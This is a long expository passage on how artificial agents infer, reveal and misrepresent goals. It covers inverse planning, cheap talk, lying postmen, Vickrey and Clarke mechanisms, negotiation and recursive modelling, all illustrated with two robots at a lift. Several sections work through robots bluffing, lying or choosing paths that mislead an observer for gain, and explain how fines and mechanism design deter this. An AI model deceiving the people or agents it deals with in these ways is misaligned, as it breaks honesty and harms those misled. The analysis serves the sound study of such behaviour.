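The simple rule does almost as well as the best model because most paths point plainly at one goal. They differ on clips in which the alien walks round a wall when a gap would have led it straight to goal B. When its next moves could then lead to either A or B, people rate A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien that wanted B would probably have used the gap. The simple rule no longer takes the detour into account by then, so it rates them about equally. An agent like Amber could use the rule in easy cases and keep the longer calculation for places where several goals lie in the same direction.

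*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to scenes in which one agent may be helping or hindering another's attempt to get up a hill or open a box. The observer, again watching from outside, considers goals that refer to another agent's success. Amber needs to consider such goals to tell whether Blue, standing in the lift doorway, is holding the door for Amber or is in the way because it is still loading.

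In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, people had to predict the moves of a virtual agent that threatened their character in a game. Afterwards they reported what the agent valued, including how much it valued reaching them, and 99.3% of them were more accurate than chance. A model that combined goal inference with learning the agent's habitual actions fitted their predictions better than either did alone. People seem able to infer an opponent's goals from its behaviour, though this opponent had fixed preferences and no reason within the game to hide them.

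### Recovering payoffs from choices

A goal such as "be upstairs" doesn't specify how much Blue minds a delay. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell formulated in 2000, starts from observed behaviour and searches for payoffs under which that behaviour would be the best available. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from payoffs and searches for a policy that earns a lot.

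Amber might assume that Blue's cost for a trip is t for each minute plus b for each unit of battery, without knowing t or b. It then sees Blue make two choices:

- Blue takes a route of 4 minutes and 2 units instead of one of 6 minutes and 1 unit. If this was its best choice, 4t + 2b ≤ 6t + b, so b ≤ 2t.
- On another day it takes a route of 6 minutes and 1 unit instead of one of 5 minutes and 2 units. Then 6t + b ≤ 5t + 2b, so t ≤ b.

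Together, the choices show that Blue values a unit of battery at least as much as one minute and at most as much as two. Amber can now predict that Blue would use a unit of battery to save three minutes, even if it has never seen Blue face that choice. Amber can also offer a deal that Blue ought to accept, saving Blue time in return for battery, or the reverse.

The two inequalities also hold if t and b are both doubled. Blue's choices don't depend on the scale of its payoffs, so the scale can't be inferred from them. The inequalities hold even if t and b are both zero, which would mean that Blue cares about nothing and chose its routes at random from a set it finds equally good. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent whose payoffs are all equal, so a method of this kind needs a further rule to exclude that answer.

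### One behaviour, several explanations

The trouble with scale is a mild form of a more general *identification problem*. Different goals can lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour alone may not be enough to identify the goal. Suppose Blue passes the lift every morning and climbs the ramp. It may want to be upstairs and either dislike waiting or wrongly believe that the lift is broken. Or it may have no interest in the upper floor and use the ramp to test its motors. Telling Blue that the lift works would help only if Blue believes it is broken.

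A goal that fits an agent's behaviour better is not necessarily the agent's actual goal. Baker and colleagues observe that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, and that an observer can always improve the fit by adding subgoals. For example, "Blue wants to visit each of the squares that it visited, in that order" fits any path perfectly but doesn't help the observer predict where Blue will go next. Their model with subgoals therefore gives each added subgoal a lower prior probability.

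The problem is worse when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Suppose Blue has payoffs u and always picks the action with the highest payoff. An imaginary Blue with payoffs −u that always picks the action with the lowest payoff would make the same choice in every situation. Amber can't tell the two apart however many choices it observes, although what is good for one is bad for the other. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues. The two descriptions are about equally simple, because reversing two signs turns one into the other.

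How much this ambiguity matters depends on why the observer wants to know Blue's goal. A self-interested Amber needs to predict what Blue will do, and both versions of Blue do the same things. But someone who wanted to help Blue, or to judge whether a deal is a synergy, would need to know which version was real. Amber should worry about partial ambiguity, where two explanations fit everything it has seen but predict different next actions by Blue.

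Watching the agent in more situations can reduce that kind of uncertainty, as with the two route choices. If Blue sees other robots coming out of the lift, it will probably change its route if it had wrongly thought the lift was broken, but it will not if it is testing its motors. The explanations must predict different actions in the new situation, because a hundred more mornings like the others would add almost nothing.

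Observers can also assume that agents are roughly rational, which rules out the imaginary Blue. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) notes that cost-based methods rest on this assumption, since they count an action as evidence for a goal when it fits a nearly optimal plan. The assumption is reasonable for most robots but much less safe for people, who misjudge distances and forget what they set out to do. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) studies agents that plan imperfectly and compares its algorithm with a version of plan recognition as planning. The older method was accurate but took up to 30 times as long, and it could not account for failures that the agent can't undo. For example, if Blue drops its parcel down the lift shaft, no plan can then deliver it, so an observer that assumes every goal remains reachable can't recognise that Blue was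 trying to make the delivery.

When behaviour leaves a question open, observers answer it from their priors. *What people learn from punishment* studied how people interpret an authority's decision to punish. Their conclusions about how wrong the act was and about the authority's motives depended on what they had believed about each beforehand and how sure they had been. Two robots with different priors can likewise watch Blue make the same turn and rationally disagree about where it is going.

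A third remedy is *active probing*, in which the observer acts to provoke an informative response. Suppose Amber presses the lift's "up" button. Blue will then press "down" nine times in ten if it is going down, but only one time in ten if it is going up. If Blue leaves the button alone, Amber's belief in Up rises to 0.86. This probe is worth 1.2, compared with 0.8 for watching Blue turn, so if Amber can do only one of the two, it should probe as long as pressing the button lowers its payoff by less than 0.4. However, a self-interested Blue may respond misleadingly, because it may realise why Amber pressed the button and it gains 3 if it can persuade Amber to wait.

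### Agents that know they are being watched

An agent that knows someone is watching can choose its actions partly for what they reveal. A plan is *legible* if it helps an observer tell its goal from the alternatives. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, by Persiani and Hellström, describes a way to produce legible plans for any problem written in a standard planning language. One use is in teams of people and robots. The planning agent models the observer as a program that infers goals from actions, much as Ramírez and Geffner's does. This observer model gives a goal the top score when the observed actions fit one of its optimal plans, and a lower score the more they depart from one. The agent can then look for actions that give its own goal a high score and the other goals low scores.

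An agent can sometimes make its goal more legible without taking a longer route. In the hall with goals L, M and R, suppose that Blue is going to L, three squares up and one to the left. It can move up first or left first, and both routes take four moves. If it moves up, an observer using the cost-difference formula gives L a probability of 0.27 and thinks M more likely. If it moves left, the observer gives L a probability of 0.68, because robots bound for M or R would have little reason to go that way. If Blue wants others to keep clear of L, it should move left first.

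The same choice lets Blue mislead the observer without taking a longer path, by starting upwards so that the observer expects it at M. In other cases the agent has to take a detour to disguise its goal, and must decide whether the observer's mistake is worth the extra distance. Either way, the deception works only if the observer is paying attention and reasons as the agent expects.

At the lift, Blue shares Amber's interest in a clear signal when it is going up. If Blue always turned towards the upward queue on those days, and still did so on one in five of the days when it was going down, the clue would be worth 1.12 to Amber instead of 0.8, and Blue would never miss a shared ride. But when Blue is going down, it gains 3 if Amber waits by mistake, so it also has a reason to turn towards the upward queue then.

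Suppose Blue still turns towards the upward queue with probability 0.8 when it is going up, but with probability q when it is going down. If Amber knows q, the clue is worth 1.28 − 2.4q to it, as long as this is above zero. The clue is worth 0.8 when q is 0.2, as before, but only 0.08 when q is 0.5. Once q passes about 0.53, Amber should ignore the turn and take the ramp every day.

Some bluffing is good for Blue. If a false turn doesn't reduce its payoff, Blue's average rises from 6.72 when q is 0.2 to 7.26 when q is 0.5. But if it bluffs so often that Amber stops paying attention, its average falls to 5.4, because it loses the shared rides as well. Blue would do best to limit its bluffing. On any single trip down, though, bluffing is always the better choice, so a Blue that considers only today's trip will make the clue useless to both of them. If going to the wrong queue reduces Blue's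 payoff by more than 3, the turn stays informative without any restraint.

Amber is most at risk when it doesn't know that Blue is bluffing. If Blue always turns towards the upward queue when going down, but Amber still thinks it does so one time in five, Amber averages 4.88, when it would have got 6 without watching Blue at all. Inferring goals can therefore leave a self-interested agent worse off than ignorance would, and an agent that can't tell whether to trust another should give less weight to actions that are easy to fake.

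### Models that learn to infer goals

Cost-based inference needs a description of the world and a planner. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained a neural network to predict agents in small grid worlds from records of their past behaviour. The network had no built-in assumption that agents plan efficiently, so it could learn the habits of agents that don't, but it needed training records from many similar agents.

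In the same year, Raileanu and colleagues proposed that an agent use its own policy to infer another's goal, and they tested the idea in both cooperative and competitive games. Amber's policy determines what Amber would do for each goal it might have, so Amber can work out which of those goals would have made it act as Blue just did. Amber doesn't need to learn a separate model of Blue, and the method works well if the two are alike. But if Blue is too wide for the short corridor and takes a longer route, Amber may wrongly infer that Blue is going somewhere else.

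Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human writing, can suggest explanations for behaviour in situations that nobody has modelled. In *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), Cross and colleagues had a language model write hypotheses about another agent's strategy, use each to predict that agent's next behaviour, and favour those whose predictions were correct. Because the hypotheses are sentences, nobody has to list them in advance. They tested the system on Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, and reported better results than earlier language-model agents and reinforcement learners in competitive, mixed-motive and collaborative games. Those tests are closer to Amber's position than most, because the other players could have interests of their own. However, a hypothesis about an agent's strategy can predict its behaviour well and still be wrong about the goal behind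 it.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) uses a language model to supply the likelihoods for Bayes' rule. In the experiment, a person and a robot arm built a structure together from nine coloured pieces. Each saw a picture of how the finished structure should look from its own side, but neither saw the other's picture. The structure had to match both pictures.

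The robot began with four candidates for the person's picture, each with a probability of 0.25. For each candidate, a small language model predicted what a person with that picture would do. The robot then compared the predictions with what the person had done and shifted its belief towards the candidates that fitted. This has the form of inverse planning, but it uses the language model's predictions instead of calculating an optimal policy for each candidate. A separate, ordinary program checked each proposed move so that the robot couldn't try to place a piece in mid-air.

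Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot:

| Version | Mean steps | Finished the task | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without it | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Policy from reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of goal inference, because those versions were otherwise the same. With five people, a saving of 1.2 steps could easily be due to chance. The robot's average belief in the correct picture rose after each update, but it updated only twice per task. People could also talk to the robot, so some of the rise may have come from what they said.

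The poor result for reinforcement learning probably has more to do with unfamiliar partners than with goal inference. Four of the five participants gave up in frustration on the robot using the learned policy. In simulation, two copies of that policy succeeded in all ten attempts, taking five steps on average, but the same policy failed all ten when paired with the language-model planner. Two language-model planners succeeded six times in ten. The policy had apparently learned little beyond how to work with its training partner.

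Mangalindan and colleagues tested the person and the robot only as partners who succeeded or failed together, so neither had any reason to place a piece to mislead the other. Blue has such a reason on six days out of ten, and it could easily fool a robot that interprets its moves as those of a helpful partner.

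## Asking, telling and lying about goals

Blue knows where it is going, so Amber can ask. Whether Amber can rely on the answer depends on what Blue would gain by lying.

### Why Blue's word tells Amber nothing

The argument that Amber can't learn anything by asking has three premises:

- Talk is free. Saying "Up" takes Blue no more time or battery than saying "Down".
- Amber can't check the claim before it has to choose, and nothing happens to Blue later if the claim was false.
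- On some days, Blue gains if Amber believes something false.

The last premise holds whenever Blue is going down. If Amber believed whatever Blue told it, Blue would always say "Up", because it gains 3 from Amber's waiting whichever way it is going. Amber would learn nothing from hearing "Up" every day, since it already knows that Blue goes up on four days in ten. Amber should ignore the message and take the ramp for 6, as it would have done without asking.

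More words wouldn't help. If Amber were more likely to wait after hearing one sentence than another, Blue would say that sentence every day, whichever way Blue was going.

Game theorists call messages like these *cheap talk*. Dodell (2018) notes that the literature distinguishes cheap talk, in which the speaker faces no penalty for lying, from games in which lying carries some penalty. Blue has reason to prefer the second kind, since it averages 6.6 when Amber knows the truth and only 5.4 when Amber ignores Blue's messages.

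If Blue says "Up" every day, it lies on six days in ten, but it doesn't deceive Amber if Amber expects this. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* defines lying by a message's accepted meaning and deception by how the audience interprets the message. An agent can therefore also deceive without lying. On its way to the basement, Blue might truthfully mention that it has a parcel for the second floor, but leave out that it won't deliver the parcel until tomorrow. A rule that punished only false statements would not stop this kind of deception.

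### Making lies expensive

Amber can't check Blue's claim in time, but anyone at the lift can check it a minute later. If the building manager fines Blue more than 3 for every false "Up", based on where the lift actually goes, the fine exceeds what Blue gains from the lie, so Blue tells the truth. Amber can then believe Blue, and averages 7.6, the full 1.6 more than it gets without information. Blue has reason to ask for this rule, because its own average rises by 1.2 and it never pays the fine if it is honest.

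If the manager checks only one trip in four, the fine has to exceed 12, because Blue compares a sure gain of 3 with a one-in-four chance of paying the fine. Heavy fines also cause trouble when plans change. If Blue says "Up" in good faith and then gets an urgent call from the basement, it looks exactly like a liar. If this happens often, Blue may prefer to say nothing.

Repeated meetings can deter lying, as a fine would. Suppose Amber ignores everything Blue says after Blue's first lie. Lying then gains Blue 3 today but loses it an average of 1.2 on every later day, so honesty is the better choice if Blue expects to meet Amber on at least three more days. This deterrent requires that Amber can recognise Blue, which isn't certain if a firm can repaint its robots. It also fails if Blue knows which meeting will be the last, because Blue has nothing to lose by lying then.

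### Vague answers can be honest

Crawford and Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that even free, uncheckable talk can carry some information when the agents' interests partly agree. Their result is easiest to see in a variant of the lift example.

Suppose Blue will reach the lift some time in the next ten minutes. Blue knows when, but Amber considers every moment equally likely. Amber wants to arrive at the same time as Blue. Blue wants Amber to arrive one minute later, so that Blue can load first. Each is less satisfied the further Amber's arrival is from the time it prefers.

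If Amber believed exact times, Blue would always add a minute to the true one. Amber would learn to subtract a minute, Blue would add two, and eventually the figures would mean nothing. But Blue can honestly say "soon" if it will arrive within the first three minutes and "later" if it won't. Amber responds to "soon" by arriving after 1.5 minutes, the middle of that period, and to "later" by arriving after 6.5. If Blue will arrive after exactly three minutes, it wants Amber there after four, which is 2.5 minutes from either response, so it has no preference between the two words. Blue prefers "soon" if it will arrive before the three-minute mark and "later" if it will arrive after it, so it has no reason to lie. Amber's average error falls from 2.5 minutes to 1.45.

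Agents can communicate more precisely when their interests are closer. If Blue wanted Amber to arrive only 12 seconds after it, they could use five different messages. If Blue wanted a gap of 2.5 minutes or more, no message would be informative.

Vagueness doesn't help Amber in the original example, because Blue always wants Amber to wait. In the variant, their interests partly agree, since an early Blue wants Amber to come early and a late Blue wants it to come late.

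### Postmen who hide and invent letters

Agents that bargain over who does which job have to tell each other what jobs they have. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) examines when agents can gain by lying about this. In a *task-oriented domain*, each agent could do all its own jobs alone, and no agent interferes with another. The agents negotiate only to save effort by redistributing the jobs.

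The standard example is two postmen with separate sacks of letters. A postman may hide a letter or claim to have one that doesn't exist. The invented letter is a *phantom* if he couldn't produce it when required to hand it over, and a *decoy* if he could write it on the spot.

Suppose a post office and seven mailboxes are evenly spaced around a ring road 8 units long. The first postman has one letter for the next mailbox clockwise and another for the third mailbox anticlockwise. The second postman has one letter, for the mailbox directly opposite the post office. Each would travel 8 units alone. One trip round the ring delivers all the letters, so if both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes it, and each expects to travel 4 units.

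Now suppose the first postman hides the nearby letter. His remaining letter appears to need a journey of only 6 units, so he can refuse to go round the ring for 8. If the postmen can agree only on who takes which letters, the only efficient deal that leaves neither worse off is for the second postman to take both declared letters. The second postman travels 8, as he would have alone. The first postman secretly delivers the hidden letter and travels 2 instead of 4.

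An *all-or-nothing deal* removes the advantage of hiding a letter. The agents hold a lottery to decide which of them does every job, with the odds set so that each saves the same expected amount. The declared journeys are 6 and 8, and one trip of 8 covers them both, so there are 6 units to save and each postman should save 3. The first postman therefore gets a 3/8 chance of making the trip. If he makes it, he passes the hidden letter's mailbox on his way round, but if he doesn't, he still has to travel 2 to deliver that letter. On average he travels 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25, which is more than the 4 he would have travelled if honest.

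A postman can also use a decoy to gain from the same lottery. Suppose the first postman's round takes 6 units, the second's takes 4, and a combined round takes 7. If both are honest, the lottery gives the first postman an expected journey of 4.5. He instead claims to have a letter for a mailbox that lies on his own route but well off the combined one. His declared round still takes 6, but the combined round appears to take 9. Combining the rounds therefore appears to save only 1 unit, and the lottery gives him an 11/18 chance of doing everything. If he loses, he travels only 7 units, because he has no letter for the extra mailbox and can skip it. His expected journey falls to about 4.3, while the second postman's rises from 2.5 to 3.5.

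Whether an agent can gain by lying therefore depends on both the kind of deal and the way costs combine. A domain is *subadditive* if doing two sets of jobs together never costs more than doing them separately. It is also *concave* if adding a job to a set never raises the cost by more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one. The decoy violates concavity because it adds nothing to the cost of the first postman's round but 2 to the cost of the combined round. A domain is *modular* if the cost of two sets together is the sum of their costs minus the cost of the jobs they share. Postal rounds are subadditive, database searches that share intermediate results are concave, and faxes, where each number called has its own fixed price, are modular.

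The table shows where each lie can benefit an agent in at least one encounter. In a *pure* deal, the agents divide the jobs between them. In a *mixed* deal, they divide the jobs into parts and then draw lots for who takes which part.

| Domain | Type of deal | Hidden job | Phantom job | Decoy job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Subadditive | Mixed | Pays | Pays unless fined | Pays |
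| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Pays unless fined | Pays |
| Concave | Pure | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Concave | Mixed | Pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Pure | Pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Mixed | Pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

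A fine deters a liar from declaring phantom letters, because the lottery may require him to hand over a letter he doesn't have, but it doesn't deter him from declaring decoy letters, because he can write those.

Whether an agent gains by lying can depend as much on the shape of the map as on the rules of the deal. *The case of the lying postman* reports that lying with decoy letters never benefits an agent on a map without loops. Postal rounds on such a map are concave, so this result agrees with the table.

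These results cover two agents whose jobs don't interfere with each other. Lying is harder to prevent when actions have side effects, as they do at the lift.

### Rules under which honesty pays

Choosing the type of deal so that nobody gains by lying is an example of *mechanism design*, which changes the rules of an encounter without making the agents any less selfish. This is useful in practice because agents no longer have to outguess one another. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that an agent with a reason to lie may put a lot of effort into discovering the other's true goal, and that two agents who do this sometimes make choices that benefit neither.

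The best-known truthful rule is the Vickrey auction. Suppose three robots could carry a parcel, at costs of 18, 20 and 23. Each states a price, and the robot with the lowest price gets the job and is paid the second-lowest price. If all three are honest, the robot with a cost of 18 gets the job and is paid 20. It would gain nothing by asking for 19, because its own price doesn't affect what it receives, and it would lose the job by asking for 21. The robot with a cost of 20 shouldn't ask for 17 either, since it would win the job but receive only 18. To get honest prices, the customer pays 20 for a job that one of the robots would have done for 18.

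The *Clarke tax* extends the idea to joint decisions. Suppose three robots must agree on where the idle lift should rest. Amber would gain 4 if it rested on the ground floor. Blue would gain 3, and a third robot 2, if it rested in the basement. Each states its gain, and the choice with the larger total wins. Here the basement wins by 5 to 4. Any robot whose statement changed the result pays a tax equal to the others' net loss from the change. Without Blue, the ground floor would have won by 4 to 2, so Blue pays 2. Without the third robot, the ground floor would have won by 4 to 3, so that robot pays 1. Exaggeration doesn't help Blue, because its tax depends only on what the others state.

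The tax has to leave the group, because if Amber received Blue's payment, it could raise that payment by overstating its own gain. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore treat the tax as waste that a stable rule requires. Here the waste is larger than the benefit. The robots gain 5 from the basement and pay 3 in tax, which leaves 2. They would have had 4 if they had simply chosen the ground floor.

Neither rule would make Blue tell the truth at the lift. Both rely on each agent knowing what the outcome is worth to it, but Amber doesn't know what waiting is worth until it knows where Blue is going. If Blue falsely says "Up", Amber will sincerely report a gain of 4 from waiting. Blue then appears to have made no one worse off, so it pays no tax. Unlike the tax, the manager's fine works, because it depends on where the lift actually went.

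There is also a limit that no choice of rules can get round. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, and either might turn out to value the item more, no rules can meet all of these conditions at once:

- both take part willingly
- both do best by being honest
- nobody outside has to put in money
- they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does

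Suppose Amber holds the next slot for the lift, which is worth 3 to Amber and 7 to Blue, so a sale would create a gain of 4. Amber has an incentive to overstate its valuation to raise the price, and Blue has an incentive to understate its own to lower it. One way to remove both incentives is to make each agent's price independent of what that agent says, so that Blue pays 3 and Amber receives 7. But each then gets the whole gain of 4, so an outsider has to pay the 4 that Blue's payment doesn't cover.

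The loss need not be large. If each robot's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, perfect trading would produce an average gain of 1.67. The best rules that work without outside money produce 1.41, or 84% of that. Under those rules, the robots trade only if Blue values the slot at least 2.5 more than Amber does, so they miss the smaller gains.

### Asking why

So far the agents have argued about things they had already mentioned, such as a slot or a sack of letters. Sometimes the better deal involves something neither has mentioned. If Amber and Blue both ask for the lift at noon and exchange only offers, one of them gets it and the other waits. But if Amber asks why Blue wants the lift and learns that it only wants its parcel from upstairs, Amber can offer to bring the parcel down, and Blue no longer needs the lift.

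Rahwan and colleagues study this as *interest-based negotiation*, in which agents discuss the goals behind their demands. Asking why an agent wants something can reveal another way to reach its goal, as with the parcel. It can also reveal a mistaken belief that Amber can correct, such as the belief that the ramp is closed.

An agent's reasons for a demand often lie outside the negotiation. Munroe (2005), in *Motivation and Autonomy for Pre-Negotiation*, observes that many models treat a negotiation as unrelated to anything else the agent is doing. His counterexample is a shopper haggling at a market stall. The right to return an item is worth something only if the shopper will be back in the area soon, and gift-wrapping matters only if the item is a present. An agent that doesn't connect the bargaining with its other plans can't work out what to ask for or explain why it wants it.

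Knowing the reasons also helps when there are several things to divide. Suppose both robots want the lift and the fast charger at noon, and value them as follows.

| | Lift | Charger |
|---|---|---|
| Amber | 7 | 3 |
| Blue | 2 | 8 |

If Amber and Blue toss a coin for each item, each can expect a payoff of 5. If Amber takes the lift and Blue takes the charger, Amber gets 7 and Blue gets 8. They could reach this swap by exchanging offers alone, but each will probably begin by demanding both items, and a refusal shows only that the other agent wants more. If Blue explains that its battery won't last until its next job and that it could easily use the lift later, Amber can propose the swap at once.

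Blue may have a reason to lie. It could claim that it badly needs the lift, agree to "give it up", and ask Amber in return to take over sweeping the charging bay, a chore that would reduce Amber's total by 1.5, to 5.5. Amber would accept because that is still better than the coin toss, without knowing that it might have had 7. The robots would still have found the joint gain, but Blue would have lied to take more of it. If Blue asked for something that reduced Amber's total by more than 2, Amber would refuse, and both would lose the benefit of the swap.

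### Reading priorities from offers

An agent that doesn't trust the other's reasons can look at the other's offers instead. Suppose the robots are dividing an hour of the lift and an hour of the charger. Blue asks for 20 minutes of the lift and 40 of the charger. Amber refuses, so Blue proposes a different split that it seems to like equally well, 35 minutes of each. Blue has asked for 15 more minutes of the lift to make up for 5 fewer of the charger, so it seems to value one minute of the charger as much as three minutes of the lift.

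Amber can use this estimate to improve on Blue's first proposal. It offers Blue 5 minutes of the lift and 45 of the charger, which is worth as much to Blue as that proposal if the estimate is right. Amber gives up 5 minutes of the charger and gains 15 of the lift, which it values more.

Amber's estimate of the ratio depends on the assumption that Blue likes its two proposals equally. If the second was a small concession, the estimate will be slightly wrong, so a cautious Amber would offer Blue a minute or two more than the calculated amount. Several offers give a better estimate than two, but each round of bargaining takes time.

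In Munroe's thesis, a buyer uses a seller's past offers to judge, before bargaining starts, which issues the seller will be fixed on and which it is willing to negotiate. If buyer and seller are fixed on different outcomes for an issue, that issue is deadlocked, and the buyer may do better to approach another seller. The buyer can therefore rate possible sellers by the kinds of disagreement it expects with each.

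Offers are harder to fake than reasons, because the other agent may accept them. If Blue pretends to care about the lift by asking for 50 minutes of it and only 10 of the charger, Amber may agree, and Blue will be left with a flat battery. Blue can bluff more safely by asking for plenty of both, then giving up time on the lift slowly, as if it needed that time.

### Choosing what to say

Agents also have to decide whether a message is worth sending. In *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001) propose that an agent treat speaking like any other action. The agent works out the expected payoff of its best action if it stays silent. It then predicts how a message would change what the others do, and works out the expected payoff of its best action in that case. The value of the message is the difference between the two payoffs. The agent sends the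 message with the highest value, or stays silent if no message would increase its expected payoff.

In their main example, two scout robots can gather information from a low point worth 2 and a high point worth 4. Each robot tries to maximize the total value of what both observe, minus a penalty for its own travel. The first robot's penalty is 1 for reaching the low point and 2 for reaching the high one, and the second robot's penalties are the reverse. Trees stand between the second robot and the high point, and the first robot thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the second can see past them. It therefore expects the second robot to stay where it is, and plans to go to the high point itself, for a payoff of 4 − 2 = 2.

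If the first robot tells the second about the high point, the second will go there and the first can take the low point. This raises the first robot's payoff to 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, which makes the message worth 3. Announcing "I will observe from the high point" is worth only 1, because the second robot remains unaware of its best option. If the message about the high point gets through with probability p, it is worth 3.6p − 0.6, or nothing if p is below one sixth. In a variant where both robots can see both points but the second may mistake the first for a bush, announcing a plan is worth 2, while saying "I am not a bush" is worth only 0.5.

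Some true messages harm the speaker. In a simulated missile defence, one battery would lower its expected payoff by 1.26 by announcing that it would shoot at the smaller of two missiles. Information never has negative value to an agent deciding alone, because the agent can ignore it, but a speaker can't make the hearer ignore a message.

Under this rule, a selfish agent that considers only the present encounter has no reason to answer a question just because another agent wants to know something, since that wish doesn't affect its own payoff. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suggest that it can respond if it treats the question as an admission of ignorance. Suppose only one tree blocks the view, so that the first robot is 99% sure that the second can see the high point. Telling the second robot about it would raise the first's expected payoff by 0.04. If sending a message lowers that payoff by 0.1,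 the first robot stays silent. Then the second robot says, "I cannot see through the tree." The first robot's expected payoff drops to 2, and telling the second about the high point would now raise it by 2.9, after subtracting 0.1 for the message, so the first robot answers.

The second robot can also calculate whether to ask a question. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance of another point behind the tree, worth 2, with 1 deducted for the trip. Going there without asking would be worth 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2. If it asks first, it will go only when the answer is yes, so asking is worth 0.4 × (2 − 1) − 0.1 = 0.3, where 0.1 is the deduction for asking.

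To see whether people choose messages in the same way, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee gave several of these missile-defence problems to 32 graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering. The students played the part of one battery and chose from six options, including silence. The results for three of the problems were as follows.

| What the battery is unsure of | Best message by the rule | Value | Students who chose it |
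|---|---|---|---|
| Which missile the other battery will take | "I'll shoot down A" | 7.31 | 24 of 32 |
| Whether the other battery can see missile B | Where B is and how large | 3.64 | 22 of 32 |
| Whether the other battery has short-range interceptors | "I'll shoot down B" | 2.63 | 27 of 32 |

The agreement is good, given that there were six options. Nine of the ten students who disagreed with the rule in the second problem chose the message that it ranked second. But the two batteries were defending the same territory, so no student had a reason to mislead the other battery. The scout robots also both benefit from whatever either one observes. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee assume in these examples that the agents tell the truth about their intentions.

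Without that assumption, the same rule can lead Blue to lie. When Blue is going down, saying "Up" is worth 3 to Blue if Blue expects Amber to believe the message, and nothing if Blue expects Amber to ignore it. Blue therefore can't work out what to say without modelling what Amber believes about Blue.

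## Agents that model each other, and how deep a model is worth its cost

To judge what Blue means by "Up", Amber has to consider how Blue expects Amber to respond to it. That depends on what Blue thinks Amber believes about Blue. Prediction becomes recursive like this whenever two agents try to predict each other.

A *nested model* is a model of another agent that includes that agent's models of others, and its *modelling depth* is the number of levels it contains. At the lift, each robot can try to reason one level deeper than the other:

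- Depth 0: Blue says where it is going, without considering how Amber will react.
- Depth 1: Amber expects an honest Blue, so it waits if it hears "Up" and takes the ramp if it hears "Down".
- Depth 2: Blue expects Amber to believe it, so it says "Up" every day.
- Depth 3: Amber expects Blue to say "Up" every day, so it ignores Blue and takes the ramp.

At depth 4, Blue would realise that Amber ignores what it says, so Blue would gain nothing by saying something different. Reasoning further doesn't change what either robot does. Amber's average payoffs are as follows.

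| | Blue is honest | Blue always says "Up" |
|---|---|---|
| Amber believes Blue (depth 1) | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Amber ignores Blue (depth 3) | 6 | 6 |

Amber does best when it reasons one level deeper than Blue. If Amber believes a Blue that always says "Up", it gets 0.8 less than it would by taking the ramp every day. If it ignores an honest Blue, it gets 1.6 less than it could have. An agent can therefore do worse by modelling another too deeply or not deeply enough, even if thinking takes no time.

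### The Recursive Modeling Method

In *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee set out a general procedure for this kind of reasoning, which they first developed to coordinate robots in a nuclear reactor. The agent starts with its own payoff matrix, which lists its payoff for every combination of actions the agents could take. To predict what the others will do, it writes down the matrix it thinks each of them faces. If it knows something about how those agents predict one another, it adds further matrices below theirs, and so on. It can also consider several possible matrices for the same agent and give each a probability.

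At the level where its knowledge runs out, the agent assumes that every action open to the other agent is equally likely. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that the nesting must end because no real agent can acquire infinitely many levels of information about another. The agent then solves the tree from the bottom up. It finds the best action in each of the lowest matrices, uses those actions as predictions in the matrices above, and continues until it reaches its own matrix.

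They demonstrate the method on the two scout robots that can observe from a low or a high point. Counting what both scouts observe and subtracting Scout 1's own travel, Scout 1's payoffs are:

| | Scout 2 goes low | Scout 2 goes high | Scout 2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout 1 goes low | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Scout 1 goes high | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Scout 1 stays put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Scout 2 has only a one in ten chance of seeing the high point, so Scout 1 needs two matrices for it, one for each case. Scout 1 knows nothing about how Scout 2 predicts Scout 1's actions, so it treats them as equally likely in both matrices. If Scout 2 can't see the high point, going low is worth 0 to it and staying put is worth 1, so it will stay put. If it can see the high point, going there is worth 3.67, compared with 2 for staying put and 1.33 for going low, so it will go high.

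Scout 1 therefore expects Scout 2 to go high with probability 0.1 and to stay put with probability 0.9. In Scout 1's own matrix, going low is then worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, staying put is worth 0.4 and going high is worth 2, so Scout 1 goes high.

Game theorists usually avoid the chain of nested predictions by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. But a game can have several equilibria. When the two couriers meet at the narrow crossing, either could go first while the other waits, and both outcomes are equilibria, so a courier can't decide whether to go from the equilibria alone. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee cite the game theorist Ken Binmore, who compares choosing between equilibria to deciding which root of a quadratic equation is right without knowing where the equation came from.

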